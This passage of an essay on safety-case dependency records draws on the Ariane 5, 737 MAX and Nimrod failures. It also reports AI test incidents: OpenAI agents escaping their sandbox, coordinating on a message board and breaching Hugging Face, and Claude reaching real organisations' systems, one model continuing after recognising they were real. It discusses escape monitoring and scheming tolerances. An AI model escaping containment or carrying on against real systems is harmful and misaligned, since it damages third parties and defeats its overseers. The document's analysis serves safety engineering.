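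The Board thought that declaring the unit's limits would have revealed the mismatch. This is plausible, but according to the report, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would also have exposed the fault, even if nobody knew about the assumption. The project had planned to include the real units in its system simulations but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified.

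The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended including flight data in the test requirements. It also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment. It wanted justification documents to receive "the same attention as code", and it wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of checking that verifications had taken place.

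### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The original safety assessment had relied on the 0.6-degree limit.

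According to a 2020 timeline of the certification by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. Those engineers could have read the 0.6-degree limit recorded in the assessment without learning that it was out of date.

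An international panel of regulators reached similar conclusions in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's certification plans for it. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's finding that the documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Fragmented documents make a change especially hard to trace because each reader sees only part of what it affects.

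Inside Boeing, the failure is better described as noticing the change but not acting on it. Its engineers knew they had raised the limit, but the company did not think this made a malfunction more serious. It also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the many alarms that a failed sensor can set off at once.

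It is less certain that an updated assessment would have prevented the crashes. The FAA's review (2022) lists several safety issues with MCAS, including its authority over the stabiliser, its use of a single sensor and its ability to repeat its commands after a reset. Correcting only the 0.6-degree figure would have left the last two in place.

### OpenAI's isolated tests

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the safety of the test depended heavily on isolation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the intended setup, in which each agent had a computer inside a sandbox and OpenAI controlled the agent's network access separately. Some tests were meant to run without internet access, while others allowed agents to browse in limited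 ways or install software packages.

OpenAI had described the isolation and, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), had also tested and validated the sandbox. The assumption that the sandbox would hold against these models failed when they found previously unknown flaws. The relevant change was in what the models could do, so an engineer looking only for changes to the sandbox would have had no reason to repeat the validation.

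Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued soon afterwards that OpenAI had relied on a static assessment from the start of the test. He said that each new capability a model acquires during a task should lead to a fresh decision about its tools and whether to continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, shows that staff had several occasions to make such a decision.

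| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using a message board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
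| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service was compromised | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

By 27 June, responders had evidence that agents were no longer isolated from one another, but they did not act on it. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, so they were unaware that the isolation had failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the June decision, but there may have been an earlier warning. The Stack relays a *Financial Times* report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to this kind of hacking incident.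 If that is right, someone doubted the isolation before it failed.

Of the events in these reports, the June decision best shows why invalidating conditions should be written in advance. The on-call staff had to work out for themselves whether a message board among agents mattered. A rule such as "stop the test if agents that should work alone can exchange messages" would have settled the question, though the staff might still have overruled the rule. OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

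OpenAI did act on a failed assumption in another case that summer. Its paper *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

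In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI concluded that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. It now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and has its strongest models continually try to escape so that it can find weaknesses. Monitoring suits this problem because it can detect that sandboxing has failed even if nobody remembers which conclusions depended on it.

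Both pieces of evidence that the new monitoring works come from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the system works, since OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. The September incident, in which a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a monitoring tool had also worked on 27 June, so a fast alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the run.

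### A false statement in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents. In all three, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company noticed until the review in July, although the earliest incident dated from April.

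The dependency was recorded in the prompt, but nobody noticed that it had failed. The case resembles that of Graydon's two reviewers, except that here two organisations relied on a statement that neither had checked properly. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The false statement also contributed to the harm. Because the prompt said Claude had no internet access, Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said it did have access. People could easily make the same mistake. An engineer who reads "isolated from the internet" in a record will probably take less care than one who finds the field empty.

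Some of the models had evidence that the statement was false. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the assumption had failed and that it had reached a real system, but it carried on. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and can't establish that newer models are better in this respect.

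Anthropic had run the tests without the safeguards of its released products, for the same reason as OpenAI. It now writes that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". That sentence states a clear dependency, but it would have been more useful before the tests. Once Anthropic suspected a problem, it acted quickly, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began. A developer that follows the European Code's update duty would similarly have to consider incidents at other companies.

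Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved the same partner and the same false statement. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

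In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it attributed them to both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' alignment. It now requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access, have the model look for flaws under close supervision before the test, and monitor continuously. These rules are more useful than a better-worded prompt because they require someone to check whether the statement is true.

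### How engineers trace the effects of a change

Four cases can't show how often dependencies get lost in ordinary work. The largest survey on the subject is *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues. They asked practitioners how they determine which safety evidence a change affects, and received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 fields. Respondents most often did this work entirely by hand, and the difficulty they mentioned most often was insufficient tool support. The survey relies on engineers' own accounts of what they do, so it doesn't measure how many affected items they miss.

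Borg and colleagues also interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India who worked on an industrial automation system. They spent roughly 50 to 100 hours a year analysing the impact of changes, and they disagreed about what the task involved and how important it was. An AI developer that changes a prompt or filter every week might have to do this analysis far more often.

Kelly and McDermid proposed a method for it in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). It applies to arguments in Goal Structuring Notation and has five steps:

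1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case, such as a design change or a surprising incident.
2. Express the challenge in terms of the diagram, by finding the element that may no longer hold.
3. Follow the lines from that element to the claims it supports.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, and check whether it challenges anything else.

The last step matters because a repair is also a change. If the developer of the chemistry assistant installs a more accurate but slower output filter, the developer may also have to change how the assistant displays its answers, which starts the process again. The diagram shows which claims a change might affect, but the engineer still has to judge which ones it does affect.

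The method is sensible, but its first step requires somebody to recognise a challenge. An engineer on Ariane 5 would have had to see the new flight path as a challenge to software that had worked for years, and the on-call staff at OpenAI would have had to see the message board as a challenge to the isolation. The later steps can't help if nobody recognises the challenge, so an automatic trigger, such as a changed cryptographic hash, is a useful addition.

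The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary software. Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 people maintenance tasks on two existing programs. For half of the tasks, participants had links between each requirement and the code that fulfils it. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. This is encouraging because such links are a simple kind of dependency record. However, participants received the links as part of the task, whereas a developer's own links may be years out of date, and its engineers may not know they exist.

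There appears to be no controlled study comparing the hazards missed by reviewers of a safety-critical change who have an explicit list of dependencies with those missed by reviewers who don't. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant a harmful change among several harmless ones and count how many reviewers in each group objected to the harmful one.

Research on whole safety cases has the same gap. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and collected the evidence for and against each. This kind of evidence can help explain why experts find the method useful, but it can't establish how many accidents the method has prevented.

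### Leveson and the Nimrod Review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers this lack of evidence a serious weakness. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she also argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks a safety case should start from how the system could cause harm, as hazard analysis does.

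Her criticism applies to dependencies too. An author who wants to finish the argument may record the conditions that are easy to defend and omit those that would be awkward to test. The decision to leave the three Ariane 5 variables unprotected fits this pattern fairly well, since the engineers had a reason to want to do without the protection and then found an argument that it was unnecessary.

Leveson's paper drew on the Nimrod Review, an official report that severely criticised an aircraft's safety case. Fourteen people died in September 2006 when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct. He traced the danger to design changes over two decades. Engineers had fitted hot ducts close to fuel tanks, and later added refuelling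 equipment that made a fuel overflow possible.

BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which should have caught this combination. The safety case listed the danger of fuel near hot pipes but underestimated the risk. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. He warned of a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

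This is the clearest example of a document failing even though it mentioned the danger. In terms of the three categories, the hazard was recorded and some people saw it, but they did not act because they had misjudged it. The long safe record had the same effect on them as Ariane 4's successful flights had on Ariane 5's engineers. In both cases the record came partly from an earlier configuration, so it was weaker evidence of the new configuration's safety than people thought.

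### Whether better safety cases would be enough

Defenders of safety cases reply that these criticisms concern how people produced the documents. BAE Systems did the work badly, and its customer accepted a case that was visibly unfinished. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that people who know the aircraft write shorter ones that its operators can easily use, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong.

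The reply is fair about the content of the Nimrod case, because an author who followed the advice of Hawkins and colleagues would have had to explain why an open hazard did not undermine the main claim. It also answers part of Leveson's objection, because a developer can appoint someone to argue the other side, as OpenAI proposes to do for its training runs. A list of conditions that would invalidate the claim partly does what she wants, because whoever writes it has to ask how the claim could fail.

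But the reply can excuse too much. If every safety case that precedes an accident counts as badly produced, no accident could count against the method. Defenders of the method would need to say beforehand what a well-produced case looks like, then show that systems with such cases have fewer accidents than comparable systems without them. Nobody seems to have done this. It also matters how often ordinary companies produce good cases, because a method that works only when its users have plenty of time and no commercial interest in the answer would be of little use to an AI developer a week before a release.

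The Indian Express reports that OpenAI acknowledges it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, people can lose track of a dependency over a few design changes, as happened with the 737 MAX and the Nimrod.

Leveson objects to making someone argue that a system is safe, but in 2015 she proposed that engineers record the assumptions behind a system's safety and watch for signs that any of them has stopped being true. A developer could therefore accept her criticism of safety cases in full and still keep such a record.

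Better documentation would probably have helped most with Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, where reviewers lacked a fact that other people had. It would have helped less in Anthropic's case, where the prompt stated the dependency clearly but wrongly, and only checking the connection could have corrected the error. At OpenAI on 27 June, the responders already knew about the message board, so a clearer safety case would have changed the outcome only if it had included an instruction to stop the test and OpenAI had given them the authority to do so.

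## How to write a dependency record, and who keeps it up to date

A dependency record is more likely to stop a harmful change if it names the person who must act and the event that requires them to act. Several published formats cover part of this, but none covers all of it.

### Defeater Cards and the deployment assumptions log

A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case. For the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, one defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a card for each defeater. The researchers reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the card around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. A card records the claim or evidence under challenge, why the challenge matters, and the assumptions behind it. It also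 records what could trigger the problem, which component it affects, how engineers monitor or reduce it, and what risk remains.

One of the sample cards covers a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight and has to detect other aircraft. The drone combines radio signals, radar and camera images, and the safety argument treats these sources as backups for one another. But if a sensor is badly calibrated, combining the data can amplify errors instead of cancelling them. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. A plain list of sensors would not reveal this weakness, which is similar to that of a filter that misses the same things as refusal training.

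The sample card also mistakenly numbers the challenged claim C3.2, whereas the paper's text numbers it G1.2 and words it slightly differently. An engineer following the reference could check the wrong claim, so it is better for software to create such links. Gohar and colleagues expect software to fill in most of a card's identifying details.

The card's "who" field lists the expertise of the people and tools that examined the defeater, but the template has no field for the person responsible for dealing with it. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Some defeaters in the literature are too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work".

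A second format records what engineers assumed about where a model will run, covering the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the model's likely inputs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call it a deployment assumptions log in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a system that recognises road signs. The car's computer matches the log, but it needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation). The engineers therefore have to repeat their tests on the car's computer, and a log of the hardware alone would not have shown them this. The method is meant mainly for conventional machine learning rather than large language models, but quantisation causes the same problem in both.

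### What RobotCorp assures and what it only relies on

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes a document called an Understanding Basis, which explains why a decision-maker's information is good enough for a particular decision. One part, the system-in-context, states what the safety case assures, what it relies on without assuring, and what is out of scope. It also records how the system may change while the claim is in force.

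The paper's example is RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Its safety case divides the world as follows:

- **Assured:** the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the checks on its code, and the features of the robots that limit the damage from bad code.
- **Relied on but not assured:** Gemini 2.5 as supplied, the internet, RobotCorp's other departments, and the legal environment.
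- **Out of scope:** a full examination of RobotCorp's cybersecurity.

RobotCorp can't inspect how Google DeepMind trained the model, but it can test the agent it built from that model. The middle category is the most useful for a dependency record, because RobotCorp can't fix anything in it and has to watch for changes other people make.

The configuration consists of the model version, the scaffold (another word for the harness) and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, for example because RobotCorp moves to Gemini 2.6, the agent may only propose code, not add it to the product, until the new configuration has passed its tests. This rule is stronger than a note asking engineers to retest, since they can't use the new version fully until they have retested. But one of the participants pointed out that the agent could become more capable without any change to the configuration,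 by accumulating information about the code and its reviewers. A record therefore needs a review date as well as a list of events.

RobotCorp also shows why a dependency needs a number. It had assumed, following a Google DeepMind safety case, that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI agent. RobotCorp withdrew the assumption because it had no quantity attached, so no measurement could count against it. The company would instead have to show that its checks catch a stated share of planted harmful changes without raising too many false alarms. The old assumption stays in the file, marked as withdrawn, so later readers can see what changed and why.

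Tolerances also have to sum to no more than the overall limit. RobotCorp claims that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, and allows 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal the company doesn't share. This allowance has to cover both sabotaged robot software and direct attacks on the company's systems. The draft assigns all of it to sabotaged software, but notes that the split is not yet settled.

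The paper suggests that decision-makers list what they don't understand and ask whether the decision depends on it. One participant knew only the role of Gemini's internal architecture and judged that this was enough, while another had no idea where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from and judged that this gap mattered. This applies the working test to a person's knowledge instead of a component. The trial lasted 12 weeks and most of RobotCorp's evidence is marked "to be gathered", so the trial shows that people can fill in such documents, but not that the documents prevent harm.

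### Eight fields for a record

The format below combines parts of these documents with the safety contracts, test-reporting checklists and invalidating conditions described earlier. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it with working engineers.

| Field | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Claim | The same fact can be a dependency of one claim and a description for another. |
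| Component and property relied on | Engineers can't test "the filter", only something that the filter does. |
| Tolerance | Without a limit, nobody can tell a harmless change from a serious one. |
| Evidence and the setup that produced it | A test result supports the claim only if the setup resembles real use. |
| Effect if the property fails | Staff need to know whether to withdraw the claim or rely on another safeguard. |
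| How someone would notice | A property that nobody measures can fail for months. |
| Owner | A warning achieves little unless somebody who receives it has the authority to act. |
| Event that forces a review | Engineers should know before they make a change which records it reopens. |

Definitions belong in a separate list, in line with Graydon's rule for context, and a changed definition reopens every record that uses it.

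### Three records for the chemistry assistant

The developer first has to choose tolerances that together keep harmful answers within the claimed 0.5% of harmful requests. Suppose it allows refusal training to fail on 4% of harmful requests, the filter to miss 25% of the resulting harmful answers, and the account check to let through 40% of harmful requests. Even if all three reach their limits at once, the assistant gives harmful answers to 4% × 25% × 40% = 0.4% of harmful requests. The assistant and the figures in the records are invented.

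| Field | Refusal training | Account check | Independence of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 0.5% of harmful requests receive a harmful answer | Same | Same |
| Component and property | Model 2.1 declines harmful requests | The check turns away most harmful requests | The filter catches most harmful answers that get past refusal training |
| Tolerance | Fails on at most 4% | Lets through at most 40% | Misses at most 25% of these answers |
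| Evidence and setup | 80 failures in 4,000 requests, with the final system prompt and the filter off | 100 of 500 harmful requests in the March logs got through | The filter missed 4 of the 80 answers from the refusal test |
| Effect of complete failure | The rate rises to 1%; withdraw the claim | The rate rises to 0.1%; the claim stands | The rate rises to 0.4%; the claim stands, but the account check becomes indispensable |
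| How someone would notice | 120 or more failures in a quarterly test with 4,000 requests | 150 or more of 500 in a monthly sample, or accounts on sale online | 12 or more misses in a monthly test with 80 answers |
| Owner | Head of model testing | Head of user accounts | Head of safety |
| Review event | New model, prompt, fine-tuning or number format | New login service or new partner university | New model or filter, or a jailbreak that defeats both safeguards |

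The alarm levels again allow for random variation. If refusal training really failed on 4% of requests, a test of 4,000 requests would produce 160 failures on average, and would produce fewer than 120 less than once in a thousand tests.

Crossing a tolerance means the calculation above no longer guarantees the claim. The claim may still be true, since the other safeguards may be doing better than their limits require. The owner then has to recalculate the overall rate, and withdraw the claim if the rate exceeds 0.5% or if the necessary measurements are still missing after two weeks.

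The third record has an important gap because the developer has tested whether the filter and refusal training fail together, but not whether either fails together with the account check. People who go to the trouble of buying a student account may also be better than average at writing jailbreaks. Until somebody tests this, the record should list as an assumption without evidence that the account check fails independently of the other two. This looks worse than leaving the assumption out, but it lets a reader ask for the test.

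The cloud region needs no record because none of the three safeguards depends on it, as long as a move doesn't also change the chips or the number format. The fact that the servers are in Ireland stays in the system description. The region would need its own record if the developer also claimed that students' data never leave the European Union.

### Replacing the base model

Suppose the supplier retires model 2.1 and the developer switches to another company's model. The developer could follow RobotCorp's example and give only its own staff access to the new version until the tests are complete.

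The refusal training record reopens first, because all its evidence comes from the old model. The new model gives harmful answers to 100 of the 4,000 requests, a failure rate of 2.5%. This is worse than before but within the tolerance, so the record can close again with the new figure.

The developer also reopens the independence record, even though the filter hasn't changed, because the new model may phrase harmful answers in ways the filter hasn't encountered. The developer runs the filter on the 100 answers and it misses 30, which is more than the 25% allowed. The overall rate is 2.5% × 30% × 20% = 0.15%, so the claim is still true. But the developer can no longer count on the claim staying true if the other safeguards get worse.

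It could raise the filter's limit to 40% and lower the account check's from 40% to 30%. The worst permitted case would then be 4% × 40% × 30% = 0.48%. But this would mean reopening the account check record, even though the check works as before, and lowering the alarm from 150 of 500 to perhaps 125. Retraining the filter on the new model's answers and testing it on fresh ones would probably be better because it would leave a larger margin. The account check record could also stay closed.

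A model that refuses very well leaves few answers for testing the filter. If it failed on only 0.5% of requests, the test would yield just 20 answers, too few for a firm conclusion. But the claim would then hardly depend on the filter, since refusal training and an account check at its 40% limit would give a rate of 0.2% without it.

The cloud region stays in the description even if the new model runs in Frankfurt, provided that the developer tested it there.

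### Keeping the records current

Each record should name a role rather than a person as its owner, because people change jobs. Gohar and colleagues recommend trying their cards first where one team builds a system and another maintains it, since the maintainers can't rely on memory to know why the builders worried about something. For the same reason, the record's owner should probably belong to the team that will run the system after release.

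Owners will not hear about every change, so the release software should check for them. It can compare the hashes of the model, filter and prompt with those in the records and block a release if a record is out of date. This works only for files the developer holds. A developer that uses a supplier's model over the internet can't compute a hash of the weights, so it needs a fixed version number, a contract that requires notice before changes, and a short daily test.

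Some changes don't alter any file. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks a model's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the safety requirements themselves still make sense. They cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to revisit their hazard analysis after it went into use, because the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A regular meeting with the system's users might reveal such a problem, but no failure rate in the original records would have, because nobody had thought of it as a failure.

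If AI agents work on the system, the developer should also decide whether they may edit the records, because an agent that could raise a tolerance could make its own code appear acceptable. In its safety case, RobotCorp bars the coding agent from the safety case and the review process, and gives no weight to anything the agent writes until somebody has checked it independently. According to RobotCorp's draft, this separation is so far a policy and not a technical barrier, so violations might go unnoticed.

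### Supplier, manufacturer and operator

The chemistry assistant may involve three organisations: a supplier that trains the model, the developer that builds the assistant, and a university that offers it to students. ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, considered how to divide a safety case in such situations. As Adler and Klaes describe it, the supplier makes a claim about its component, the manufacturer about the intended use of the whole product, and the operator about the actual use on its own premises. Each claim comes with assumptions, and the manufacturer checks that the assumptions made for one component match the guarantees given for another. If no component can fulfil an assumption, the assumption becomes a restriction on use, such as a rule about what workers must wear so that an infrared camera can detect them.

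For the assistant, the supplier might guarantee that the model declines at least 96% of harmful requests with a given system prompt. The developer would rely on this guarantee when making its own guarantee of the 0.5%. The developer would also need the university to close the accounts of students who leave, or the account check would let in more and more people outside the university. The owner of the account check record can't close these accounts, but can ask the university for monthly figures.

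*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes modules that people can update separately and still trace to the overall claim. This would suit suppliers that release new models every few months. It works less well when safety depends on how two modules interact. The supplier can't know how often the developer's filter misses the model's harmful answers, and the filter's test report doesn't include that rate either. The developer that combines the parts therefore has to be responsible for the independence record.

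Other industries have long dealt with parts whose makers don't know where they will be used. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a Safety Element out of Context. The maker writes down assumptions of use, the conditions in which its safety claims hold, and the car manufacturer has to check that its vehicle meets them. Railway engineers use similar "safety application conditions". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that AI developers supply the same information with their models, along with known failure modes and test results for an identified configuration. For the chemistry assistant's model, the assumptions of use might be "text input only, weights at full precision, no further fine-tuning".

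RobotCorp's experience shows what happens without this. It had hoped to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case, but that case applied to Google's internal use of the model. Reviewers took the case's threshold for severe harm to be $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's was $10 million, and several objections to the case remained unanswered, so RobotCorp had to design its own controls. The paper calls this a major structural problem for a technology with millions of users. That seems right, since most of those users have fewer safety engineers than RobotCorp.

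For its assumptions of use, a supplier only has to report the conditions in which it ran its own tests. It can't write assumptions for every possible product, so it can leave customers to compare those conditions with their products.

### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to tell customers

The AI Act already obliges suppliers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these companies need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The minimum contents, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, include:

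- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can contain it;
- the acceptable use policies;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software;
- the versions of relevant software.

Software versions and intended tasks would help the developer of the chemistry assistant fill in its setup and review fields, but none of these items would give it a failure rate. The text of Article 53, reproduced by Better Regulation, explicitly requires evaluation results in a different file, which the supplier must give to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. A customer can still argue that it needs test results to understand a model's limitations, but it would be safer to ask for them in the contract.

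The duties also depend on how the developer obtains and changes the model. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a company takes on a model provider's duties only if it substantially changes the model. If the chemistry developer added a filter and an account check, it would be responsible for its system but not for the model. The law firm Steptoe (2024) noted that the duty to inform customers doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence that meets certain conditions. A developer that builds on such a model may have to produce all the evidence itself, although access to the weights makes that easier.

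### Who should be able to read the records

Suppliers have good reason to show their records only to a regulator, because attackers could use the details and competitors could copy them. The AI Act protects trade secrets even in what suppliers tell their customers. Engineers may also be more honest in confidential records. An engineer who knows that journalists will read "no evidence on skilled attackers" may be tempted to leave the line out.

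However, a regulator with few staff can't examine every record closely, and it doesn't use the product. Adler and Klaes point out that organisations know different things, so they differ in their ability to find counterarguments. A supplier can protect its secrets by showing only its module's guarantees and assumptions, but then nobody else can find a mistake inside the module. A chemist at the university might see at once that the 4,000 test requests leave out an entire class of dangerous substances, but the AI Office probably wouldn't. Outside readers are also a defence against defeater hacking, since a company that has hidden its most serious doubt is unlikely to tell the regulator about it either.

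The best compromise is to decide field by field who can see the record. The developer of the chemistry assistant could publish the claim, the components it relies on, the owner's role and the events that force a review. A statement such as "We rely on the filter to catch most of what the model fails to refuse, and we retest it whenever we change either" would tell an attacker very little. Under a confidentiality agreement, the university should also see the tolerances, test setups and results, because it has to judge whether its own use matches the tests. Only the regulator and a few independent testers need the harmful requests and the answers that the filter missed. Those answers would help an attacker far more than knowing that the claim depends on the filter.
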